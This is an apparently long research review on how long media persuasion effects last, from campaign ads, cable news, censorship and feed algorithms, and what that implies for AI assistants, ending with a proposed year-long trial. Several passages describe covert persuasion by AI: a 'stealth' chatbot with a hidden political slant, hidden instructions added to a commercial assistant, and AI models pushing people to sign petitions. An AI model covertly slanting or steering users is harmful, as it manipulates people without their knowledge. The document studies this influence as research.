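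In 2008, when Americans had hundreds of channels and countless websites to choose from, Lance Bennett and Shanto Iyengar predicted "a new era of minimal effects", in which people would pick sources they agreed with and political messages would mostly reach those who already believed them. R. Lance Holbert and colleagues (2010) disagreed, arguing that reinforcement is also an effect, since it may turn a lukewarm supporter into a committed one. They also pointed out that people who seek out information tend to think about it more carefully, which makes a change of opinion more likely to last.

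Both arguments apply to chatbots. Users choose what to ask and often get answers that support their views. But someone who asks a question also wants to read the answer, and most advertisers can't count on that interest.

### Campaign advertisements fade within days

Early in the 2006 Texas governor's race, Rick Perry's re-election campaign let political scientists randomize when its television ads would start in 18 media markets and how many would run. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, tracked the results with about 1,000 telephone interviews a day.

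According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the ads aired. The ads' effect on opinion in the following week was −0.17 points, close to zero. At the heaviest volume, the ads cost about $3 million a week, or less than $5 for each voter persuaded, which would have been good value if the effect had lasted until the March primary.

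Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, measured more precisely how fast the effects of political advertisements fade. They matched records of where advertisements aired in the 2000 presidential campaign with surveys from its last weeks and found that the effects had a half-life of about four days. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, the immediate effects were larger, but their half-life was only one or two days and no lasting effect was detectable.

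A little of the presidential advertising's effect did last. About half of the effect that remained on Election Day came from the final week's advertisements, and the other half came from the five weeks before. If campaigns had advertised equally every day and the whole effect had a half-life of four days, the final week would have accounted for about 70%. Campaigns usually advertise more towards the end, which would raise that share. So part of the effect probably fades much more slowly than the rest, as the follow-ups of AI conversations also suggest.

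Hill, Zaller and colleagues attribute the two speeds to two ways of forming an opinion. Some people keep a running tally, adjusting their view of a candidate each time they learn something and remembering the view after they forget the reason. Others form an opinion when a pollster asks, based on whatever they remember, so an advertisement stops affecting their answer once they forget it.

The cumulative reading depends on people using a running tally of what they have learned, but they may not use it much. Hill and colleagues describe an experiment by Dona-Gene Mitchell in which participants learned one new position of a fictitious candidate each week and then rated the candidate again. Although participants kept a tally of the earlier weeks, their ratings depended mainly on what they had just read.

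Psychologists in the 1960s and 1970s tried hard to make persuasion last. They repeated the message, had people write out their reactions, and in one case used a speaker with a "gruff and stern" voice. These methods, including repetition, often worked, but ordinary political communication seldom uses them.

Most advertising and canvassing in general elections has little effect even at first. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, including canvassing, phone calls and mail, and estimated that the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Campaigns could persuade voters by contacting them long before the election, but those effects faded by election day. Contact worked better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

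Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested presidential advertisements throughout the 2016 campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. The Climate Advocacy Lab summarizes the results as a small but detectable effect on how favorably people saw the candidates and no significant effect on vote choice. The effect on favorability was about 0.05 on a five-point scale and hardly depended on who sponsored the advertisement, whom it attacked or who was watching.

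In those experiments the effects were small almost immediately after people saw the advertisement, so fading can't explain their size. A more likely explanation is that most voters already had firm opinions of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump.

### A month of CNN

An advertisement lasts less than a minute, while a regular viewer of cable news may watch for hours every evening. In 2020 Broockman and Kalla tested what happens when such viewers change channels. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News, which favors Republicans, and very little CNN. Participants watched an average of 14 hours of prime-time Fox a week (Lempinen, 2022, *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*).

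The researchers recruited 763 people willing to watch CNN for pay and randomly chose 304 to receive $15 an hour. Over nearly four weeks, they watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week, or more than 20 hours in all. They had to answer quizzes about the programs to get paid, and Picot reports in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that their average score was 12.4 out of 15.

Beliefs about the news changed most. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, the CNN group was 6 percentage points more likely than the others to think that other countries had controlled the pandemic better, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. Ratings of Trump fell by 3 points on a feeling thermometer, which measures how warmly people feel towards someone. Attitudes to policing, climate change and race hardly changed, and the researchers found no effect on how people voted in the presidential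 election.

Two months later, most participants were watching Fox again and their opinions had largely returned to what they had been before. Kalla told Yale Alumni Magazine that the later data were inconclusive, so some of the effect may have lasted.

Supporters of the minimal-effects reading can point out that more than 20 hours of television changed people's views of Trump only a little, and that the change soon faded. But it may have faded by itself, or Fox may have reversed it. Broockman and Kalla think a favorite network keeps renewing its viewers' beliefs, in which case the return of the old opinions would be evidence of Fox's influence. The study could have distinguished the two explanations by including a group that stopped watching CNN without going back to Fox, though it would have been hard to recruit one among people who watched Fox for 14 hours a week.

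They attribute the original shift to what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which each network reports the facts that suit its side and leaves out many others. Fox viewers had heard little about how the American infection rate compared with other countries' rates. They could learn from CNN without trusting it, and their opinion of it did not improve. But the viewers became more doubtful, by 0.20 SD, that Fox would tell them if Trump did something bad.

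### Eighteen months of uncensored internet

Broockman and Kalla's idea of paying people to change their news sources came from an experiment in Beijing. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) studied 1,800 university students and gave some of them 18 months of free access to a tool for bypassing China's internet censorship. For four months, they also encouraged some of these students to visit Western news sites, first with newsletters and then with small payments for answering quizzes about the news.

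Free access alone had little effect. Nearly half the students never activated the tool, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked news sites. The newsletters did not change this. Once the paid quizzes began, students who had activated the tool started reading the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*, averaging 5.6 minutes a week. They kept reading after the payments stopped, and read more in weeks when the paper covered events that China's own media had left out.

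By the end, students given both access and encouragement knew more about censored events, trusted the government less and were more pessimistic about the economy. Chen and Yang combined all these outcomes into one ranking and found that the median student in this group moved from the 47th to the 55th percentile. If the scores follow a bell curve, this is a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations.

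That shift took surprisingly little reading. At six or seven minutes a week, the students would have spent about seven hours on the newspaper in the 14 months after the encouragement ended, although they also read blocked Wikipedia pages. Much of what they read was new to them, whereas an American voter has usually heard a campaign's arguments many times.

Chen and Yang call the changes persistent, and the students still held different views from the control group at the end of the experiment. But they had been reading uncensored news until shortly before the final survey, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened to their opinions if they had stopped. The habit of reading did outlast the payments. About 23% of these students paid to keep their access, after having almost no interest in it 18 months earlier.

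### Years of television

Researchers can't randomly assign people to ten years of Fox News, so they look for differences in exposure that are close to random. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used channel numbers. Cable companies put Fox at different places in their lineups, and people flipping through channels are more likely to stop at one that comes early.

This method works only if cable companies didn't give Fox better channel positions in conservative towns, and Microeconomic Insights' *Bias in cable news* reports that they didn't. The researchers also checked satellite subscribers, who live in the same places but have a different channel lineup. Fox's position on the local cable system did not predict how much these subscribers watched Fox.

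Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that Fox raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points among viewers who watched 2.5 more minutes a week because of its channel position. The 2.5 minutes is probably an average of many households that watched no extra Fox and a few that watched much more, because such a small increase seems unlikely to have that effect on one person. Channels also tend to keep their numbers for a long time, so the estimate probably reflects years of slightly heavier viewing.

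Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that removing a partisan channel could swing vote shares by as much as 6 or 7 percent in later years, a larger effect than he and Martin had expected. That figure comes from a model of how viewers choose channels and how their views then change, and it requires much more extrapolation from the data than the 0.3-point figure does.

The longest-lasting effect comes from Italy. Silvio Berlusconi's commercial television network reached some towns several years before others in the early 1980s, largely because of where its transmitters were. Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei (2019) found that towns with early access gave his party about one percentage point more of the vote when he first ran for office in 1994, and that the difference persisted for five elections.

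In those early years the network showed entertainment and almost no news, and Berlusconi was not yet a politician. His party didn't exist, so the programs can't have persuaded anyone to vote for it. The effect was concentrated among people who had watched as children and among the elderly, the two groups that watched most. Durante and colleagues found that the childhood viewers had weaker cognitive skills and less interest in civic life as adults, and they suggest that this made them more receptive to Berlusconi's simple messages.

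### Months with a different social media feed

For three months around the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes.

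Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching an algorithm off does not undo the effects of switching it on. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Some users therefore switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, some switched the other way, and the rest kept the feed they already used.

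Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their attitudes on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes, which matches the Meta result.

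The algorithm favored conservative posts modestly. They made up about 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological one. It changed the mix of sources more, with posts from news organizations falling from 27% to 11% and the share from political activists rising.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts people follow. New users of the algorithm came across conservative activists and began to follow them, so the activists' posts would appear even in a chronological feed. People who had used the algorithm for years already followed such accounts, so turning it off left much of what they saw unchanged.

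That explanation is persuasive, but the experiment supports it only indirectly. The researchers did not turn the algorithmic feed on and then off for the same people, and they did not survey anyone months later. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from those who had kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics but acknowledge that they can't rule out differences in personality. The comparison that found an effect involved only about 1,200 people, so the true effect could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.21 SD.

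Experiments in which people left Facebook give some further support. Leaving for four weeks in 2018 reduced political polarization. Leaving before the 2020 election appeared to lower support for Trump slightly, though the result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. People who leave Facebook also lose access to the accounts they follow, which they keep when only their feed changes.

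### What separates lasting effects from fading ones

The table puts the field studies side by side, with the Coppock experiments for comparison.

| What people saw | How long | Did they choose it? | Effect | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas campaign advertisements | Up to 3 weeks | No | Candidate's standing up 4.7 points | Gone a week later |
| Campaign contact in general elections | Usually one brief contact | No | About zero on vote choice | Early effects faded by Election Day |
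| Presidential advertisements in 2016 | Under a few minutes | No | 0.05 on a five-point scale | Measured soon after viewing only |
| CNN in place of Fox | 4 weeks | Paid volunteers | 6 to 7 points on some beliefs, 3 on Trump | Mostly gone after 2 months |
| Uncensored news in Beijing | 18 months | Paid for part of the first 4 months, then by choice | About 0.2 SD | Yes, while students kept reading |
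| Fox News at an earlier channel number | Probably years | Yes, with a nudge | Republican vote up 0.3 points | Viewing continued |
| Early access to Italian commercial television | Several extra years | Yes, once it was available | Berlusconi's vote up about 1 point | Five elections |
| Facebook or Instagram without the algorithm | 3 months | Paid volunteers | None detected | No effect to follow |
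| X with the algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | Paid volunteers | 0.12 SD | No later survey |
| X with the algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | Paid volunteers | None detected | No effect to follow |

Longer exposure does not reliably produce a larger effect. Three weeks of advertisements in Texas moved opinion more than three months of an altered Facebook feed. The studies measured different things in different units, but allowing for that does not change the conclusion.

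Whether exposure continues is a much better guide to whether the effect lasts. Opinion returned to roughly where it had been after Perry's advertisements stopped and after the Fox viewers went back to Fox. The Beijing students kept reading, and their views stayed different. Hill and colleagues conclude the same from advertising, writing that effects may be "held in place by a long-term flow of communication", and they expect minimal effects when the flow stops.

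The Italian result is the main exception, because the towns that got Berlusconi's channels early still voted differently in the 1990s, when the whole country could watch them. If Durante and colleagues are right about the reason, years of viewing had changed viewers' abilities and interests, which don't revert the way an opinion about a candidate does.

All the evidence on exposure lasting years comes from natural experiments with television, and nearly all the evidence on short exposure comes from randomized trials. When their results differ, no single study could show whether the length of exposure or the method is responsible. Natural experiments can have small biases that randomization would remove, and these can easily produce an effect of one percentage point.

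An effect that lasts under continued exposure also doesn't prove accumulation. Fox could be changing its viewers' beliefs further each year or only keeping earlier changes from fading. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) tested for accumulation by randomly assigning people to receive partisan articles about legalizing marijuana in one week or in two successive weeks. They found no reliable sign that two articles did more than one, but their estimates were far too imprecise to rule it out. They calculate that a proper test would need at least 12,000 people, even if the second article had as much effect as the first.

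Earlier experiments tend to suggest that persuasion saturates with repeated exposure. Baum and colleagues cite one in which a second round of partisan editorials added less than the first, and another in which repetition added nothing. A single conversation with a chatbot has a much larger effect than a news article, so researchers could test repeated exposure to AI with far fewer people.

### How far an assistant resembles a slanted channel

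An assistant with a political slant could leave things out, the power that Broockman and Kalla consider most important in cable news. A user who asks for a summary of the week's events sees only what the assistant includes. Unlike a television viewer, the user can ask what is missing, but they need some idea of what to ask about. Kalla's covert chatbot may be a poor test of this kind of slant because it added arguments and did not control anyone's news.

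But chatbot users get much less politics than the Fox viewers, who had chosen a political channel and watched it for 14 hours a week. Few American adults ask chatbots about elections. Most users are closer to the Beijing students who had free access to foreign newspapers but never opened one. The same experiment suggests that this could change quickly, since four months of encouragement started a habit that lasted more than a year.

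People also choose an assistant for different reasons than they choose a news channel. Viewers usually pick a channel that suits their politics, so few of its viewers are opponents it could persuade. Someone who picks an assistant because it writes good emails may disagree with its slant on taxes. A slanted assistant would therefore reach many of the people Bennett and Iyengar expected political media to miss, though some would probably switch assistants if they noticed the slant.

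The X experiment suggests one way an assistant's influence could outlast its slant. If an assistant recommends a newsletter or podcast and the user subscribes, the user will keep receiving it after the company corrects the assistant. Researchers would miss this influence if they measured only the effect of each conversation, or if they removed the slant from long-time users' assistants and looked for a change.

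People talk with an AI assistant, so in one respect it is more like the opinion leaders of Erie County than a television channel. Badouard notes that some people expect chatbots to be more persuasive than earlier media because they have a human manner and hold long-running personal exchanges with users. But a friend's opinion also carries weight because people want to stay on good terms with their friends, and few users have that reason to agree with a chatbot about taxes.

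## What survey answers can and cannot show

Few users need to stay on good terms with a chatbot, but people in an experiment may want to please the researchers. Two groups' survey answers can differ even when nobody has changed their mind, and people can change in ways the answers don't show.

### Pleasing the researchers

To produce a demand effect, participants have to work out what the researchers expect and then decide to help. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested how often this happens by repeating five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and telling a random share of them what the researchers hoped to find. In one experiment, participants chose between news stories from outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC, and some had just read that the researchers expected people to prefer an outlet friendly to their own party.

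Without any hint, about a third of participants could pick the right hypothesis from a list. Telling participants the hypothesis raised that share but did not increase the effects in the experiments. Telling them the opposite hypothesis did not change the effects either.

When Mummolo and Peterson offered a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, enlarged one effect by 14 points and another by about 5. People from a commercial survey panel did not respond even to the bonus, apparently because many had not taken in the hypothesis.

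Mummolo and Peterson also worked out a worst case from the people who were best at guessing a study's purpose. It would inflate an 18-point effect to about 21 points, a difference that matters only to researchers looking for very small effects. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), likewise concludes that the problem is limited and that good design normally deals with it.

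Experiments with AI conversations may be more vulnerable than the ones Mummolo and Peterson repeated to participants giving the answers they think the researchers want. Someone who spends 14 minutes hearing the case for a policy and then sees the same question about it again can probably guess the study's purpose. Someone in the control group, who chatted about a neutral topic, has far fewer clues.

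But a wish to please can't easily explain why AI beat human persuaders, because both groups of participants had just heard arguments for the same policy. Many participants in those experiments took part several times, which gave them more chances to work out the purpose, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that the AI's advantage was already present in participants' first session.

Researchers could also measure the problem directly by creating demand on purpose, as *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) proposes. In an AI experiment, researchers would tell some people that they expect the chat to raise agreement, and tell others that they expect it to lower agreement. The effect without any demand should lie between the two results.

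### Answers people construct on the spot

People can also give a sincere answer that they would not have given a week earlier. The research on campaign advertisements suggested that some people form an opinion only when a pollster asks. In 1992 John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued that most people do this on most policies, averaging whatever considerations for and against come to mind.

The order of questions can change survey answers a lot. In 1948, 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit Communist reporters from abroad. The figure was 73% when interviewers had already asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. The earlier question had made people think about fairness, and few can have changed their minds about Communism between the two questions.

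A chatbot could have the same kind of effect. Suppose someone usually thinks of two reasons for nationalizing the railways and two against, and so rates the idea at 50. After a chat, they also think of a third reason in favor, so three of the five reasons favor it and the rating rises to 60. If they have forgotten the new reason by next month, the rating returns to 50.

The 10-point rise is real, and it would matter if the person voted that afternoon. But nearly all the experiments measure opinions minutes after the chat, which overestimates the effect on people's settled opinions.

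Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that their follow-up helps with both problems, because effects that last for months are hard to explain by inattention or by people saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Participants answering out of politeness would have to remember which side their partner had taken five to ten months earlier and still want to please the researchers.

This is a good argument that the 1.9 points that remained were sincere, but it doesn't show that the other 11 were. Suppose 3 of the original 12.9 points came from politeness. The chat would then have changed opinion by 9.9 points, and the share remaining months later would be 19% instead of 14%. A demand effect therefore makes persuasion look stronger at first and less durable than it is.

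### Noise and inattention

Random error, such as a slip with the slider, makes influence look smaller when researchers report effects in standard deviations. It doesn't bias the difference between two groups in points, because it pushes answers up as often as down.

Suppose people's true opinions have an SD of 20 points and the random error has an SD of 15. Their squares add (20² + 15² = 25²), so the recorded answers have an SD of 25. A 5-point shift is 0.25 SD of true opinion, but the researchers will report 0.20. Averaging four questions with independent errors would reduce the error SD to 7.5 points and raise the estimate to 0.23.

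Carrillo and colleagues measured trust in AI with eight questions but conviction and opinion change with one rating each, so the outcomes they cared about most were probably among the noisiest.

Inattentive participants also reduce the effect in points. If a tenth of participants ignore both the message and the question, the measured effect falls by a tenth. Mummolo and Peterson suspect that many survey experiments estimate the effect of showing people a message, whether or not they take it in. Inattention should be less of a problem in a chat, where participants have to write replies.

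### People whom AI has already influenced

An experiment can only measure what it adds to everything participants have already heard. Druckman and Leeper (2012), in *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments*, call these earlier influences pretreatment and note that researchers had almost entirely neglected them.

The saturation formula from the advertising research shows how much pretreatment could reduce the effect of a later conversation. If the arguments for a policy can move someone by at most 20 points, and years of reading have already moved them by 10, the next conversation will have half the effect it would have on a newcomer. A researcher who found that small effect might wrongly conclude that the arguments were weak.

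In the British experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This fits the idea that better-informed people had already heard some of the AI's material, but they may also have held firmer views. The figures also measure only AI's lead over human persuaders, not its total effect.

A control group can also keep using AI during a trial. Suppose researchers give an assistant to one group and let the other carry on as usual, in a country where 49% of people already use one. If using the assistant shifts opinion by 5 points, the treatment group moves by 5 points and the control group by about 2.5. The measured effect would be about 2.5 points, half the true figure.

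Researchers who record how much each group uses AI can correct for this by dividing the measured effect by the difference in use between the groups, here 51 percentage points. The correction is less reliable if the existing users have had their assistants for years, because their views may have shifted by more or less than the newcomers' views. Kalla's eight-week experiment avoided this problem because nobody in the control group could get the stealth chatbot anywhere else.

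### When a few people change a lot

An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose a trial has 500 people in each group, and the chatbot moves 5% of its users by 20 points and has no effect on the rest. Those 25 people might have gone from mild opposition to clear support, but the group's average rises by only 1 point.

With groups of this size and a standard deviation of 25 points, a 1-point effect is too small to detect. Researchers can gain precision by accounting for each person's earlier answer, but if answers usually vary by about 10 points between surveys, the confidence interval still runs from roughly −0.3 to 2.3, which includes zero.

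Counting large changes works slightly better here. Random variation would move about 11 people in the control group 20 points or more towards the chatbot's side, while about 23 people in the treatment group would move that far. That difference is on the border of what chance could produce. The researchers also could not tell which of the 23 the chatbot had changed, because about half would have moved that far anyway. Surveying each person several times would help to separate a lasting change from a one-off answer.

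If the chatbot moved another 25 people by 20 points in the opposite direction, the average would not change. Average conviction was stable in Carrillo and colleagues' trial, but individual participants' convictions could still have changed in this way.

How much a hidden minority matters depends on the topic. In an election, 25 people who each shift by 20 points may matter no more than the 1-point average suggests. If the topic is a conspiracy theory or a decision to stop taking medicine, those 25 people are the main concern.

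### Signing a petition without changing one's mind

Even a precise measure of opinion may be a poor guide to what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments conducted in September 2025 and March 2026 with 14,779 British adults. In conversations that averaged seven minutes, AI models tried to get participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates from the campaign.

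Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave an average of 8 pence more of their bonus to the organization behind the petition. In the second, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

These results can be consistent because the conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who already did. A supporter might rate a cause at 6 out of 7 both before and after the chat but sign only because the AI asked, and an attitude scale would not detect that effect.

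In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing attitudes but the least effective of the eight for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. Letting the AI combine all the techniques reached 23.7 points, and helping people plan when and how they would act also did well.

The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.18 across those eight strategies and 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment. With so few strategies and conditions, the confidence intervals are wide, running from about −0.6 to 0.8 for the eight strategies and from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the 15 conditions. There could be a moderate correlation that the experiments were too small to reveal.

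The evidence about learning is stronger. In both experiments, the conditions in which people said they had learned most also changed attitudes most, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. The correlations for signing were slightly negative, so information seems to matter much more for opinions than for actions.

The evidence that AI can produce action is mixed. Carrillo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI was about as persuasive as humans overall but weaker at changing what people intended to do than at changing their attitudes. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and a paid participant may do it partly to be agreeable. The experiments can't show whether AI would be as good at getting people to volunteer or go on strike.

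### Advice that changes spending but not understanding

Economists have found a similar gap in how households respond to inflation. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and randomly assigned them to four groups. The first group was told the actual rate of past inflation, the second had up to five minutes to discuss with an AI assistant what inflation meant for their spending and saving, the third got both, and the fourth got neither.

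The inflation figure changed what people expected, and the conversation gave them advice on how to respond. Gorodnichenko and Heil varied the two separately, so they could estimate how strongly a change in expected inflation affected spending, with and without the AI. Economists call this effect the pass-through from beliefs to actions.

People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally told them to cut back. The advice changed the pass-through to planned and actual spending. But people remained about as uncertain as before, and their understanding of economics and explanations for rising prices were much the same. Researchers who tested only what participants knew or believed would have concluded that the AI had very little effect.

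Gorodnichenko and Heil suggest that people may know what is going to happen but not what to do about it. Someone who expects higher prices could buy a car now, pay down a mortgage or move their savings. An assistant that recommends one of these can change the person's finances without teaching them anything about inflation.

Financial records can reveal such changes without a survey. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, linked investors' conversations with an AI assistant to the trades they made on an American wealth management platform. She compared portfolio changes among investors who adopted the assistant at different times. Adoption increased investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points.

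Trading records avoid the problem of people telling researchers what they want to hear. But Baldinger did not randomly assign investors to use the assistant. Some may have turned to it because they had already decided to diversify, and would have moved their money anyway.

### Whether these errors could reverse the conclusions

Demand effects and measuring soon after exposure exaggerate AI's immediate influence, so correcting for them supports the minimal-effects reading. Correcting for random error, earlier exposure, contaminated control groups or minorities whose changes are hidden in the average supports the cumulative reading. For political attitudes, the likely corrections are too small to reverse the main findings.

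Subtracting 3 points for politeness from the AI effect in the British experiments leaves about 10 points, which is still a large change for one conversation. Kalla's stealth estimate of 0.034 SD could instead be too low. Correcting it for both the random error and the contaminated control group in the examples above would raise it to about 0.08 SD, less than a quarter of the open conversation's effect, and his design largely rules out the contamination.

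Pretreatment is the most serious challenge to the minimal-effects reading. If years of AI use had already changed people's views as much as it could, every new trial would show only small effects, even if AI's total influence had been large. But the open conversation in Kalla's experiment showed that people's views on that policy could still change substantially.

Demand effects are a bigger concern for small estimates. The worst-case demand effect of 2 to 3 points is larger than both Kalla's 1-point stealth effect and the 1.9 points left in the British follow-up. A demand effect that large is unlikely in either study, though, because Kalla's chatbot hid its aim and the British participants had months to forget their partner's aim.

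A small average effect on attitudes is much weaker evidence about actions. If the petition results hold for everyday use, an assistant could get many people to act on views they already have, even though a survey like Kalla's would show almost no change. An assistant might also change people's ratings without leading them to act.

### Questions that researchers seldom ask

Wardle and colleagues object that most studies define persuasion as a short-term change in attitude. They would also count changes in behavior and in how people look for information, and would combine experiments with interviews, repeated surveys and close reading of the conversations. Several kinds of change would be easy to miss on an agreement scale.

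An AI assistant might change which issues people think are important. Someone whose assistant often mentions crime in its news summaries could keep the same view of sentencing but start choosing candidates based on it. To test for this, researchers could ask people before and after a trial to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. They could also have people choose between imaginary candidates who differ on several issues, and calculate how much each issue affects their choices.

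Surveys capture changes in whom people consult less well, because people are bad at remembering where they looked something up. Participants in the ChatGPT trial said whether they would choose an AI or a human for personal matters, but they may act differently in practice. A short diary, or browsing records that participants agree to share, would show whether they still call a friend, check a second source or stop after the AI's first answer. Researchers could also plant a doubtful claim in an assistant's reply, record who checks it, and correct the claim at the end.

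Researchers could find out what people come to want by offering them the same real choices at the start and end of a trial. Participants might divide a payment between cash, a charity and a subscription to an AI companion, or choose how to spend a free hour. Asking them later whether they are glad of their choices would help distinguish a preference they have come to enjoy from a habit they would rather not have.

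People may also start to describe a subject as their assistant does. Two people can both rate immigration at 40 while one calls it a strain on services and the other a threat to the nation, and their friends will hear very different arguments. Researchers could collect short essays months apart, written without AI help, and have readers who don't know each writer's group compare the wording and reasons with the assistant's. Recording people speaking would be safer, because writers can paste in text, as one participant in the Italian trial may have done.

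## Longitudinal studies that would decide between the two readings

Better survey questions would help only in a study that runs long enough for influence to build up. Kalla's trial lasted eight weeks, and in the stock model very different five-year totals look identical at that point. A longer trial could separate them, provided that people on each side commit themselves in advance to what it should find. These are the points on which their forecasts differ:

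| What researchers would measure | Minimal-effects reading | Cumulative reading |
|---|---|---|
| Effect over the weeks | Levels off within about three months | Still growing after a year |
| Effect of doubling the dose | Adds little | Nearly doubles the total |
| Six months after exposure stops | Almost nothing left | More than half left |
| Adding a weekly newsletter for the other side | Cancels most of the effect | Removes a small part |

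The stock model gives rough estimates for the first and third rows. If the slant in Kalla's study had continued for a year, its effect would have reached about 0.04 SD with all of it fading quickly, or 0.09 to 0.10 SD with part of it fading slowly or never.

The forecasts differ even more once the influence stops. Six months later, the fast-fading effect would be practically zero, with less than 1% remaining, while the effect that has a slow part would keep 58% to 70% of its size, or about 0.06 SD.

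Numbers like these also make an unwelcome result harder to explain away. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) forecasts that it will be difficult for AI to change public opinion durably at scale. That may well be right, but without a figure for "durably" or "at scale", the forecast could be reconciled with almost any finding. The claim that "small effects add up" is similarly hard to refute without numbers.

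Fading alone would not make the extra exposure in the dose row useless, because doubling each day's push doubles the maximum total effect, however quickly the effect fades. Someone who expects small effects only because they fade should therefore still expect a daily slant to move people further than a weekly one. If it didn't, the cause would have to be saturation.

An equally strong competing source would cancel the effect of the assistant's slant under both readings, so a study that used one couldn't decide between them. It would be more useful to test a competing source that people might really encounter, such as a weekly newsletter against a daily assistant, rather than a correction that the researchers deliver themselves, as Costello and colleagues did.

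### A year-long trial, step by step

1. Recruit people who already use one assistant regularly, and survey their opinions twice before changing anything. Carrillo and colleagues had no such starting point for conviction. Two early surveys also show how much answers wander by themselves.

2. Randomly assign people to five groups. The first keeps an unslanted assistant. The others get a slant for one conversation, for one day a week, for every day, or for every day along with a weekly newsletter arguing the opposite case. Kirk and colleagues did not randomize people between one session and a month of them.

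3. Put the slant in the assistant people already use, on a subject they often raise, such as housing costs. This removes forced exposure. In every group, including the unslanted one, the software should record each time the subject comes up. Without that record, a weak result could mean weak arguments or hardly any arguments.

4. Keep the slant in place for at least a year and survey people after 1, 4, 8, 26 and 52 weeks. A single survey at the end could not distinguish an effect that is still growing from one that levelled off in the spring.

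5. Measure opinions outside the chat. A polling company could ask about housing among a dozen other subjects and never mention the assistant, which gives participants little reason to answer politely. The researchers could add a real choice, like the petitions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*.

6. Remove the slant, leave people their assistant, and survey them again after one, three and six months. The companionship results from the month-long trial of warm and cold AI stop at the last conversation.

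Several late surveys are worth the money because an effect might even grow after exposure ends. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports a hint of this. People who had to come up with arguments against their own side seemed to get better at seeing the other side's perspective, and the improvement seemed to appear later but last longer. The sample was too small to establish this delayed effect, and neither column of the table includes the possibility.

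The third step is the hardest to carry out. An outside team could build an app that adds a hidden instruction to each request and forwards it to a commercial model, but participants would have to switch from the app they know. An open model gives the team more control. Kirk and colleagues chose to alter their model's internal activity partly because users' instructions are less likely to override such a change than to override a written prompt.

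### How many people it would take

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. For two groups of equal size, the number needed is:

*people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²*

Here *d* is the effect in SDs, the 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For an effect of 0.034 SD, the formula gives about 13,600 people per group.

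Surveying people beforehand greatly reduces the required sample, because most of the differences between their final answers were there from the start. If first and last answers have a correlation of 0.8, the first explain 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in the last. Only the remaining 36% counts as noise, so the required sample falls from 13,600 to about 4,900 (0.36 × 13,600).

A correlation of 0.8 is optimistic over a year, since people change their minds for many reasons. At 0.6, each group would need about 8,700 people. Averaging several questions and several surveys would offset part of this increase.

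Existing trials are much smaller than this. Google DeepMind's researchers planned *Tailored to you* around 380 people per group, which they calculated would give at least 90% power to detect an effect of 0.30 SD. That was reasonable for their questions about closeness and disclosure. With groups of that size and no first survey, a trial would detect an effect of 0.034 SD about 8% of the time, barely above the false-positive rate.

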